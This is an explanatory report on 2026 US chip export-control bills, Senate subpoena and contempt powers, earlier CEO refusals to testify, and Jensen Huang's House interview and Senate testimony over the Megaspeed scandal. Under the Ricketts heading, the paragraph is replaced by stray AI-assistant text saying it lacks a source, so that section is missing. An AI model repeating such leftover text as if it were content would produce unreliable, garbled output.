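The Chip Security Act deals mainly with smuggling. Cotton leads the effort in the Senate, and Warren said in February that she would join him. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a leading supporter in the House.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the product. Commerce could choose among software, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the bill does not necessarily require electronic tracking.

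One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer in a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. This can show, for example, that a chip is no longer in Malaysia. It does not work if the chip is disconnected, and it cannot identify a customer renting the chip remotely.

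Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections could still be announced in advance. The Super Micro case supports her objection, because the defendants allegedly had time to set out replica servers before inspectors arrived. She also thinks a year is too long to wait.

Chip companies have also opposed the bill because tracking would add to their costs and because foreign customers may be wary of hardware that reports its location to an American company. The claim that tracking would be unworkable is harder to defend. Nvidia privately told Foster that the bill's requirements were technically feasible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America in November 2026.

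Nvidia has since adopted a similar idea. On 30 November, days before Huang was due to testify, it announced a larger export-control programme (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). According to Faisal, companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia could withdraw or weaken this requirement at any time. If Congress passed the bill, Commerce would set the requirement, which would also cover other chipmakers.

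### MATCH Act: the machines that make chips

The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give their governments 150 days to align their export controls with U.S. controls.

Washington already has some influence over these companies. Mast credited Trump with preventing ASML from selling China its most advanced tools. The bill would also cover repairs and maintenance of restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned this work outright, but negotiators agreed to let companies apply for US permission, according to Faisal. That matters to ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

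Warren told the June hearing that the bill has sponsors from both parties. Ricketts is probably its main Republican sponsor in the Senate, since Banks named him, Cotton and McCormick as the other Republicans with export-control measures in the defence bill. McCormick's measure concerns remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

Nvidia is not known to have taken a public position on the MATCH Act. The company could benefit because the act would make it harder for Huawei and other Chinese competitors to expand production. But Beijing could retaliate by further restricting Nvidia's sales. In July, the Chinese government denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

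### What would happen to one H200 order

Suppose a Chinese internet company with no known military ties orders 1,000 H200s from Nvidia. Each bill would treat the order differently.

| Rules | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Current rules | Nvidia applies to BIS, which reviews the order case by case. If BIS approves, the chips pass through the United States, where the government charges 25%. Beijing must then let them in. |
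| GAIN AI Act, September 2025 text | Nvidia offers the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days. If they want 400, no more than 600 can go to China. If any American orders for H200s or comparable chips are backlogged, BIS refuses the licence. |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 text | BIS refuses the application until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy. It can then approve a new application after making the certifications and giving Congress at least 30 days' notice. |
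| AI OVERWATCH Act, July 2026 version | BIS can approve the order after certifying to Congress that it will not undermine US supply, violate end-user controls or help unauthorised users gain remote access. |
| Chip Security Act | Nvidia still needs a licence. Once Commerce's requirement takes effect, the chips also need a security mechanism. |
| MATCH Act | The order is unaffected, but the buyer may find it harder to get Chinese chips instead. |

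None of the bills would permanently ban this sale. GAIN might have come closest in practice, because it would have blocked the order as long as American customers were waiting.

A location check would also reveal little about these chips, because the buyer would have permission to keep them in China. It might show that someone had moved them to another city, but not that the buyer had rented them to the Chinese military.

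### From the June hearing to December

Congress was already considering the defence bill when Warren asked Scott to schedule a markup. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version on 4 June by 44 to 12, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different one on 12 June by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. Both votes were on the defence bill as a whole, not only on the chip bills.

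| Bill | June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Sponsors had turned to AI OVERWATCH, which Warren called a "re-work" of it | Not among the bills agreed for the defence package |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Approved by House Foreign Affairs; awaiting a markup in Senate Banking | Agreed for the package, with an 18-month ban |
| Chip Security Act | Approved by House Foreign Affairs; awaiting a markup in Senate Banking | Agreed for the package |
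| MATCH Act | Awaiting a markup in Senate Banking | Agreed for the package, with softer rules on servicing |

In late June, a House member submitted text to the House Rules Committee (2026) that closely matches the Chip Security Act. The committee decides which amendments reach the House floor. It is unclear whether the House voted on the text.

The Senate bills advanced without a known markup in the Banking Committee. In mid-July senators added all three to the manager's amendment, a package of changes jointly proposed by the defence bill's leaders. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three, and the administration had still not stated its position publicly, according to a press report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished as *Tech* (2026).

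Democrats then held up the bill that contained Warren's measures by voting against starting debate on 14 July, because they objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, complained that they could have asked for specific votes on Iran instead, according to his office's *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk reported, with only six Democrats in favour.

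The delay gave opponents of the chip measures more time. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the measures. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress in November to leave them out of the NDAA and to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

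By then the scandal over Megaspeed had made that argument harder to win. Many Republicans were signalling support for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Scott endorsed the measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported, citing Politico.

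Huang's position had apparently changed too. At the hearing, Banks described Nvidia's campaign against GAIN, then asked him, "And now you're saying you're for it?" Huang would give up little by supporting an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures that weekend. He said that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips, citing a Ronald Reagan Institute survey. When asked directly about the subject, 57% of respondents favoured strict limits and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The survey's 64% figure came from a broader question about whether trade policy should put national security first.

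### Who could block the bills

A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a markup. Mast used his position to advance his own bill, while Scott gave Warren no date in June. Adding the bills to the defence package avoided the need for a markup, but the negotiators still needed Scott's consent. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker they had to win over.

The Senate majority leader decides when to bring up a bill, and beginning debate usually takes 60 votes. A united minority can therefore delay the whole defence bill, as Democrats did in July. If that minority wants the chip measures to pass, it risks losing them by delaying the bill.

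Opponents can also target a provision during negotiations between the two chambers, when a few senior members can remove it without a separate public vote. Negotiators removed GAIN this way after it passed the Senate. The December 2026 agreement made another such removal less likely, but both chambers still had to pass the final text.

Trump could then sign the defence bill or veto all of it, because a president cannot veto individual provisions. A veto would also delay the bill's measures on military policy and pay. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him with the required two-thirds majority in each chamber. He is not known to have threatened a veto over the chip measures.

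Once a bill became law, the Commerce Department would still decide how strictly to apply much of it. The department would choose the chip security mechanism and make the certifications for H200 sales. Congress could object to a licence during the review period, but if Trump supported the sale, stopping it would probably take another two-thirds vote.

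## Chief executives who refused Senate committees before

Other chief executives had turned down Senate committees before Huang. In the best-known cases, most appeared once the committee was ready to subpoena them. Warren could not issue a subpoena alone in June 2026.

### Who can issue a subpoena

U.S. Senate Rule XXVI lets every standing committee require witnesses to attend, and each committee decides how to use that power. Under the Banking Committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the chair can subpoena a witness with the ranking member's agreement, or a majority of the committee can vote to do so.

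Scott could not have acted alone either. Most Senate committees have a similar rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). A Senate subpoena therefore usually has support from both parties, or from nearly all of the majority. The Homeland Security committee is an exception, because its chair only has to notify the ranking member. In the House, most chairs can issue subpoenas on their own.

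Warren already wanted Huang to testify, so she needed only Scott's agreement or, without it, a majority of the committee. POPVOX's *Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* lists 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. If everyone voted, she would have needed every Democrat and two Republicans.

The Republicans most likely to join Warren were Banks and Ricketts, who had sponsored chip bills with her, and Kennedy, who distrusted Huang. But a senator who supported those bills might still not have wanted to defy Scott, the committee's Republican chair, over Huang, whom Trump had just taken to China. If Scott had refused to schedule a vote, a majority of the committee could have called a special meeting under Senate rules, but no Republican is known to have offered to help Warren do that.

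### What the minority can do

Under Senate Rule XXVI, a committee's minority members can call witnesses of their choice for at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before it ends. On the Banking Committee, six of the 11 Democrats would have had to ask. It is not known whether they made a formal request.

Such a request would not have forced Huang to testify. A witness requested by the minority may decline like any other, and the committee does not have to issue a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015). The chair also sets the date, decides whether to administer an oath and can limit testimony to the announced subject.

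Senators rarely invoke the rule, because chairs normally invite the minority's witnesses after an informal discussion. Warren could have used it mainly to get another day of hearings. That would have answered any objection about short notice, but Huang could have declined again.

### What happens if a witness defies a subpoena

Committees prefer to negotiate, and most witnesses cooperate at least in part. A witness who objects to a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. The witness has to refuse to comply and raise the objection when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*.

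A Senate subpoena must concern a subject within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose. A subpoena to Huang about export controls would probably have met both tests easily. He could not have defeated it by arguing that Democrats wanted to embarrass him, because courts do not examine senators' motives.

The Senate can respond to defiance in three ways: a criminal referral, a civil lawsuit or detention on its own authority.

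Deliberately defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison. To seek a prosecution, the committee reports the refusal to the full Senate, which by long practice then votes on a resolution. If it passes, the case goes to the US attorney in Washington. Under the law, that prosecutor has a "duty" to present the case to a grand jury, but the executive branch maintains that it can choose not to.

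Recent House cases show how much contempt prosecutions depend on the Justice Department. The department declined to prosecute Merrick Garland, then attorney general, after the House voted to refer him (Congressional Research Service, *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress*, 2025). In August 2026 a judge refused the department's request to dismiss the contempt conviction of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, because the department had not explained why it wanted the case dropped (Kalmbacher, *Judge declines DOJ's 'conclusory' request to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt conviction*, 2026). The department also has to decide whether to charge the investor Leon Black, who refused to give a deposition about Jeffrey Epstein (Berger, *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress*, 2026).

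If the Senate had referred Huang for criminal contempt in the summer of 2026, the case would have gone to the Justice Department of a president who wanted him on state visits, and prosecutors might well have done nothing. Even a conviction would not have forced him to testify, because criminal contempt only punishes the refusal. According to Mayer Brown (2024), a witness who cooperates later has still committed the offence, although Congress can certify that it no longer needs the case to proceed.

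A civil lawsuit is better suited to getting testimony. The Senate asks a federal court to order the witness to comply, and a witness who still refuses defies the court. Suing needs only a majority vote in the Senate and does not depend on the Justice Department, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The statute that allows these suits excludes executive officials who claim a governmental privilege, so the Senate could use it more easily against Huang than against Lutnick. The suits are slow, which is one reason Congress rarely brings them, according to Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*.

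The Senate can also use its "inherent contempt" power to have its sergeant at arms arrest a witness and hold him until he complies or the two-year Congress ends. In 1800 the Senate detained William Duane, a newspaper editor, for several weeks after he failed to appear, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither chamber appears to have used the power since the 1930s, and senators seem unlikely to revive it for Huang.

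In practice, criminal referrals and civil suits require a vote of the full Senate, where Republicans had the majority in 2026. Warren would therefore have needed Republican help both to issue a subpoena and to enforce it.

### What an oath adds

Warren complained that Huang would not repeat his public claims under oath. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath, so the oath matters less than her complaint suggests.

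A sworn witness who deliberately makes a false statement on a material point commits perjury. Most statements to committees are unsworn, but an unsworn witness can break a separate law against false statements, which carries up to five years in prison and covers investigations and reviews under a committee's authority. Congressional Research Service lawyers think this law applies to hearings, depositions and interviews with committee staff.

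The maximum prison term for perjury is also five years, and perjury can be harder to prove because courts traditionally require a second witness or other corroboration. But an oath removes doubt about whether the testimony was part of an "investigation or review", and it shows the witness and the public that the occasion is serious. Administering one would have been easy, since the Banking Committee's rules let a single senator swear in a witness.

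Both laws cover only deliberate falsehoods, not honest mistakes or poor predictions. If Huang had said at the June hearing that there was "no evidence" of diversion, prosecutors would have had to show that he knew this was false. The Justice Department would again have decided whether to prosecute.

Huang's choice of setting mattered more than whether he was under oath. Neither law covers what he told reporters in May 2025. They probably would not have covered a conversation with Warren at Nvidia's headquarters either, unless it was part of authorised committee work. The ranking member cannot start a Banking Committee investigation alone; it needs approval from the Senate, the full committee, or the chair and ranking member together.

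By refusing to testify, Huang avoided both oral and written questions. Each senator gets five minutes per round, so one round with all 24 members takes two hours. Members then have a week to send written questions, which the witness must answer within 45 days.

### Five earlier cases

The health committee in the table is the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

| Executives | Who asked | Pressure | Result |
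|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page of Alphabet, Google's parent company, 2018 | The Intelligence Committee's Republican chair and Democratic vice chair | An empty chair at the hearing | Page did not appear |
| Howard Schultz of Starbucks, 2023 | Bernie Sanders, chair of the health committee | A scheduled vote on a subpoena | Schultz testified |
| Joaquin Duato of Johnson & Johnson and Robert Davis of Merck, early 2024 | Sanders | A scheduled vote on subpoenas | Both testified |
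| Jason Citron of Discord, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Linda Yaccarino of X, January 2024 | The Judiciary Committee's Democratic chair and Republican ranking member | Subpoenas | All three testified |
| Ralph de la Torre of Steward Health Care, 2024 | Sanders and the committee's senior Republican, Bill Cassidy | A subpoena, then a criminal referral | De la Torre did not appear |

**Google.** The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to ask about foreign influence campaigns on social media. Facebook sent Sheryl Sandberg, its second-in-command, and Twitter sent its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Google offered its top lawyer, Kent Walker, but the committee wanted someone more senior and left an empty chair for Google at the hearing on 5 September 2018. It did not subpoena Larry Page, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

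Sundar Pichai, who ran Google under Page, testified to the House Judiciary Committee that December. The empty chair may have made it harder for Google to refuse again, but House Republicans also had their own complaints about the company, including alleged political bias in its search results. Pichai's appearance is therefore weak evidence that embarrassment alone gets executives to testify.

**Starbucks.** Sanders wanted to question Schultz about Starbucks' response to union organising. The company offered another executive, and Sanders scheduled a subpoena vote for 8 March 2023. The day before the vote, Schultz agreed to testify.

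The threat of a subpoena vote brought Howard Schultz to the Senate hearing on 29 March 2023, nine days after he stepped down as interim chief executive of Starbucks. He denied that the company had broken the law.

Sanders invited the chief executives of **Johnson & Johnson** and **Merck** to a hearing on why Americans pay more for medicines than people in other countries. Both declined. He scheduled a subpoena vote for 31 January 2024, but before it took place, they agreed to appear.

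They testified on 8 February with Chris Boerner of Bristol Myers Squibb, who had been willing to appear if another company's chief executive did. His condition suggests that one reason executives refuse is to avoid being the only target, which has little to do with the questions. Huang would have been the only target in June 2026.

In November 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee announced three subpoenas for a hearing on child safety. Discord and X would not accept them on their chief executives' behalf, so the committee asked the US Marshals Service to deliver them in person. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok testified voluntarily at the hearing on 31 January 2024.

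The subpoenas secured testimony from reluctant executives. Senators questioned all five about the sexual exploitation of children online, and Zuckerberg turned to apologise to families in the audience. That July the Senate passed a package of online child-safety measures by 91 votes to 3. Despite public attention to the hearing, the House did not take up the package before the Congress ended, so it did not become law.

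### Steward: a subpoena that failed

De la Torre founded Steward in 2010 and built it into a national hospital chain. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. The health committee invited him to explain why, and he declined. On 25 July the committee subpoenaed him to testify seven weeks later, on 12 September.

Eight days before the hearing, his lawyers asked for a postponement. They argued that senators had already decided he was guilty of crimes and wanted to get around his constitutional rights. The committee replied that he had to appear but could refuse to answer particular questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. He did not attend, and the committee heard from health workers and public officials.

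The committee voted 20–0 on 19 September to seek criminal contempt, and the full Senate agreed unanimously six days later. It was the Senate's first criminal contempt referral since 1971, Raymond and Knauth reported for Reuters. De la Torre sued the committee on 30 September and resigned as chief executive the next day. His lawyer, William Burck, argued that nobody could be "compelled to testify" after invoking the right in such circumstances, according to Fortune (2024).

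Two courts dismissed de la Torre's suit. The Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued over their legislative work, including issuing and enforcing subpoenas. On 31 July 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington called his arguments "wholly meritless" in *de la Torre v. Cassidy* (Millett, 2026). A witness who wants to invoke the Fifth Amendment has to attend and do so in answer to specific questions. The court noted that de la Torre could still raise a constitutional defence if prosecutors charged him.

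The ruling does not guarantee that senators will learn anything. Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease expert, appeared before another Senate committee the same week and repeatedly invoked the Fifth Amendment, according to Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026).

The US attorney had not acted on the Senate's referral by 6 August 2026, nearly two years after receiving it. Cassidy and Sanders (2026), who had by then swapped posts as chair and ranking member, wrote to the acting attorney general to ask why and requested an update by 20 August. No charge against de la Torre is publicly known.

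The committee had also voted for a civil lawsuit to compel de la Torre's testimony. According to one line of the Congressional Research Service summary, the Senate began one, but the appeals court's detailed history records only the criminal resolution passing the full Senate. The Senate therefore appears to have sought to punish him without suing to make him testify.

### When executives gave way

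In these cases, Senate committees subpoenaed seven executives or scheduled votes to do so, and six of them testified. Page faced neither a subpoena nor a scheduled vote, and he did not testify. Schultz, Duato and Davis agreed to testify before the committee had voted, so the credible threat of a subpoena was enough.

The Senate seldom enforces subpoenas. A likely reason the threat still worked is that the head of a large public company has much to lose from a contempt vote, even if no prosecution follows. De la Torre had less to lose from such a vote because his company was already bankrupt and he soon left it. He also had a stronger reason to avoid questions, as he said he feared that senators were treating the hearing as a criminal trial.

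The committee chair supported each of these requests. Sanders's side also had a majority on his committee, so executives had reason to expect him to win when he scheduled a subpoena vote. In June 2026, Warren had neither the chair's support nor a majority. Her position was weaker even than the Intelligence Committee's in 2018, because the leaders of both parties had wanted Google to appear. Google and Starbucks each offered another executive as a witness, whereas Huang offered a visit to Nvidia's headquarters.

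These five cases are well known, so they do not show how often executives refuse or how often threats succeed. Three come from one committee under one chair within about eighteen months. Invitations that executives accept without dispute attract little attention, as do refusals that a committee lets pass. A record of those refusals would be especially useful for judging Huang's decision in June, because it would show how often committees drop the matter after an executive declines.

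## November and December 2026: the chair's request and Huang's testimony

The Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, did not join Warren when she invited Huang to testify in June. In November Scott himself wrote to Huang and warned him that the committee could subpoena him. Huang testified three weeks later, two days after a long private interview with members of the House.

### The scandal and the resignation

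By early November, news organisations had reported that Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang admitted to an affair and resigned as chief executive on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump urged it to. The relationship matters for oversight because Nvidia supplied Megaspeed until June 2025, and Huang later testified that the affair began in late 2024. No court or agency is known to have found that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (Pringle, 2026) reports that China denied involvement. Huang told senators that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her sensitive or confidential information. On 3 December, a Justice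 Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### Scott's letter of 12 November

Scott wrote to Huang and Lutnick on the evening of 12 November, hours after Huang resigned, according to *Tim Scott summons Jensen Huang, Howard Lutnick to testify over Nvidia* (Coglianese, 2026). He asked Huang to appear on 3 December and Lutnick a week later. He wrote that the committee had jurisdiction over export controls, "including their application to NVIDIA's exports of advanced semiconductors". If either man failed to appear voluntarily, the committee was "prepared to use all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas", Pringle reported.

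By mentioning jurisdiction, Scott was already setting out the grounds for a subpoena. He could have issued one with Warren's agreement. Huang could not expect her to object, because she had been calling for him to testify for almost a year.

When Scott acted in November, the new developments were the reports about Alice Huang and growing Republican anger at the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. He also had less than two months left as chair, because Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January. Scott later told the hearing that members of both parties had spent months raising concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access to chips. Those concerns do not explain the timing, since the Super Micro indictment dated from March and Warren had described several smuggling cases to his committee in June.

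Trump had already said that the FBI was looking into the affair, and Nvidia's board had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, to lead an independent review.

### The House chairs' demand and Huang's acceptance

Three Republican House committee chairs also wrote to Huang on 12 November: Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs, Rick Crawford of Intelligence and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. They asked him to confirm in writing by 8pm the next day that he would give a private, transcribed interview on 1 December. If Huang did not cooperate, the Foreign Affairs Committee would subpoena him to testify "in a format of the committee's choosing", according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). The chairs set the same deadline for Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whom they wanted to interview on 2 December.

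This letter was harder for Huang to refuse than Scott's, because House chairs can usually issue subpoenas alone and these three threatened to choose the setting themselves if he declined. A private interview would at least not be televised.

Coglianese reported that Huang had already agreed to testify on Capitol Hill before the House chairs sent their letter, and that the two sides were negotiating the terms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later said he had had 27 days to prepare, which would put its first approach at about 4 November, eight days before he resigned. According to Stanciuc, Scott was saying by 18 November that both Huang and Lutnick had agreed to appear before his own committee, "hopefully before Christmas".

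The effect of the subpoena threats is therefore hard to isolate. They may have done more to set the dates than to change Huang's mind. He probably also had his own reasons to give his side of the story, since he had lost his job over the scandal. But he had declined a public hearing in June and offered no other date all summer, when nobody was threatening to compel him.

When Scott wrote to Huang on 12 November, Huang was a former executive who could have testified about Nvidia's past but not made commitments on its behalf. By 3 December he had been reinstated and could again speak for the company and announce changes to it.

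### The House interview, 1 December

Three chairs had signed the letter, but only two committees conducted the interview. Huang testified under oath before the chairs and ranking members of Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on China, according to *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

Mollman and Feldman reported more than 11 hours of questioning, while Viviani (2026) described a 12-hour session in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's marathon House interview leaves lawmakers unconvinced*. The figures are consistent if the 12 hours included breaks. By either figure, the House questioned Huang for several times as long as the Senate would two days later.

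The extra time produced many answers that he did not know or could not remember. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists five things about Megaspeed that Huang said he did not recall or know:

- how many AI chips Nvidia had sold it;
- how much revenue those sales had brought in;
- whether it had any subsidiaries;
- what checks Nvidia had made on the company or on Alice Huang;
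- why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

Huang repeatedly referred the committees to Teter, who he said was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. Given Nvidia's size, Huang could plausibly not have known the exact number of chips sold to one customer, but he is less likely not to have known why Nvidia had cut off such a large customer, especially after weeks of news coverage and preparation.

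It is also hard to prove that a witness lied when he said he did not remember, because prosecutors would have to show that he did. But Nvidia must have records of its sales and of its decision to end them, so Congress can get most of these facts from documents without relying on Huang's memory.

Huang said he had not known that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology or that the FBI had issued public warnings about Chinese spying. He said he did not know that China's military used Nvidia's chips and that he would defer to the US government on such matters. He had held a security clearance at various times but did not recall its level or whether he still had one.

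The committee also reported that Alice Huang had been alone at least once with his phone and computer in China, and that the devices held confidential Nvidia business information. This does not necessarily contradict his statement that he never gave her such information, since she could have had access to it without his giving it to her. The committee did not say that she had read or copied anything.

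Huang softened his position on smuggling. He said he had seen reports of it and did not deny them. The committees asked him several times whether he stood by his 2025 denial that chips were being diverted, but he would not say and pointed instead to Nvidia's compliance procedures.

Moolenaar said that evening that Huang had been "very naive about the challenge we face from China", in a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). On 4 December he and Mast released the full transcript and accused Huang of "willful blindness". They wrote in their summary that Huang would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale were legal, and took this as proof that he had no concern for human rights. Both men want stricter export laws and chose the excerpts that supported their case. The answer they describe is an extreme version of Huang's usual position that the government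 decides which sales are allowed and Nvidia complies.

### The Senate hearing, 3 December

Huang testified under oath before the Banking Committee, as Warren had wanted a year earlier. The hearing lasted a little over three hours, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026) in Decoding Fox News, a newsletter that published edited transcripts. Scott gave each senator six minutes for questions instead of the usual five.

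Scott said in his opening statement that "your moral failings are your own" but that national security was the committee's business. He told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Warren likewise said the main questions were not about whom Huang had slept with. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that large parts of the hearing still dealt with the affair.

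In his written statement, Huang apologised for the affairs and said he had fallen short of the standards Nvidia expected of its staff. He denied knowingly supplying smugglers and set out the company's new compliance measures. He repeated his support for open AI models, the subject of his visit to Washington in July.

#### Scott: is smuggling taking place?

Scott asked whether Huang believed that Megaspeed "or someone else" was smuggling chips. Huang replied that, "regretfully", he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines go to data centres and cloud companies, and that there were "sources of leakages" along the way.

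This was the clearest public answer he had given on the subject, but he did not name Megaspeed as one of those sources. He also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News. Both statements can be true if all the smuggling happens further down the supply chain.

That claim is hard to accept in full after the Super Micro case. One of the company's contractors pleaded guilty, which shows that people working inside a direct customer can be involved.

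#### Britt: why sell to China at all?

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang supported selling some chips to China when he agreed that Beijing was a threat. He answered that older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, Mollman and Feldman reported.

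Huang's answer was more modest than his argument a year earlier, when he told reporters that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could. His new position was close to the existing policy on the H200 and Blackwell. Britt's objection therefore applied to the Trump administration's policy as much as to Huang.

#### Ricketts: what did the board know?

I don't have a source for Huang's testimony or the senators' questions, so I can't write this paragraph accurately. If you share the hearing transcript or news coverage, I can write it from that.

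The board is a reasonable target because it supervises Huang, ordered the review of his conduct, and reinstated him eleven days after he resigned. Huang testified that Trump called him twice during those eleven days. He also said Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to give the board assurances about his return.

These calls show that the government was helping Huang return to Nvidia while regulating the company's exports and investigating one of its largest customers. They do not prove that the administration favoured Nvidia on licences. The directors could tell senators whether they accepted Vance's offer and, if so, what the officials told them.

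#### Kim: who is using the chips?

Andy Kim, who had signed several of Warren's letters to Lutnick, asked how Nvidia supervised companies that rent out computing power, including to customers that might have links to China's military. Huang said this was "precisely one of the challenges, because obviously they're not my customers".

He was right that Nvidia has no contract with those users, but November's BIS rule on remote access gives the company a legal reason to be concerned with its customers' customers.

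The company's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, addresses only part of Kim's question, because a chip's location does not show who is renting it. Huang also acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

### Warren's accusations

Warren said in her opening statement that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors, and perhaps to regulators. Her examples were his statements about smuggling, the Chinese military, Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Bell (2026), in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, quotes Huang as saying, "I made statements that were truthful."

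Calling Huang's 2025 denial of diversion a lie requires proof that he knew it was false. On the affair, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, reminded him that as recently as October he had described his interactions with Alice Huang as "normal and not unusual". Huang replied that he "did not share" that they had had sex. This omission was at best misleading, and he could not have made it by mistake.

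Warren also said that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China". If she meant sales under the current licensing policy, this was wrong, because most of the chips BIS approved are not known to have been delivered. She may have been counting weaker chips that Nvidia sold legally in earlier years.

In December 2025 she had said that Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago costing $1 million a plate, but now she suggested that he had paid $1 million to dine with Trump. When Van Hollen raised the dinner later, Huang said Trump had invited him after hearing that he was in Florida to receive an award. "I did not pay $1 million for dinner, sir," he said. He said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

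#### Has anyone investigated?

Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said. He also said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had told him to preserve or hand over records.

Commerce had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in 2025. Huang may have been answering only for himself, or he may not have counted Commerce's export officials as law enforcement. If investigators had not yet questioned Huang, one of their most important witnesses, the Justice Department official's statement that there was no evidence against him or Nvidia carries less weight.

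During the hearing, Trump wrote that the government's investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Justice Department works for Trump, so his public wish for a short investigation is a good reason for Congress to conduct its own.

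#### Did Nvidia count Megaspeed's chips?

In October, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's use of Nvidia processors and counted every one. Van Hollen asked whether Huang was now testifying that neither Megaspeed nor its affiliates had sent chips to China.

Huang said Nvidia's staff visited the data centres and compared the chips there with the number Nvidia had shipped. He said they had found no evidence to support the claims of diversion. When Van Hollen asked about the affiliates, Huang said Nvidia was "learning about the affiliates through media reports, just as you are", according to the second part of Decoding Fox News's edited transcript.

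The second answer weakens the first, because Nvidia could have matched every chip it shipped to Megaspeed and still missed chips that went to an affiliate it did not know about. Huang said Nvidia had not yet reached conclusions about the reports of Blackwell chips in China. He had told Britt that the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed.

Van Hollen also established that Alice Huang had telephoned Jensen Huang while the authorities in Singapore were holding her. Jensen Huang said she had wondered why she was being held when she had answered all their questions. He insisted that his business team had managed the commercial relationship throughout. The call shows that a customer's executive could reach him personally while under investigation, but not that he intervened in chip sales.

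### What became of Warren's questions from June

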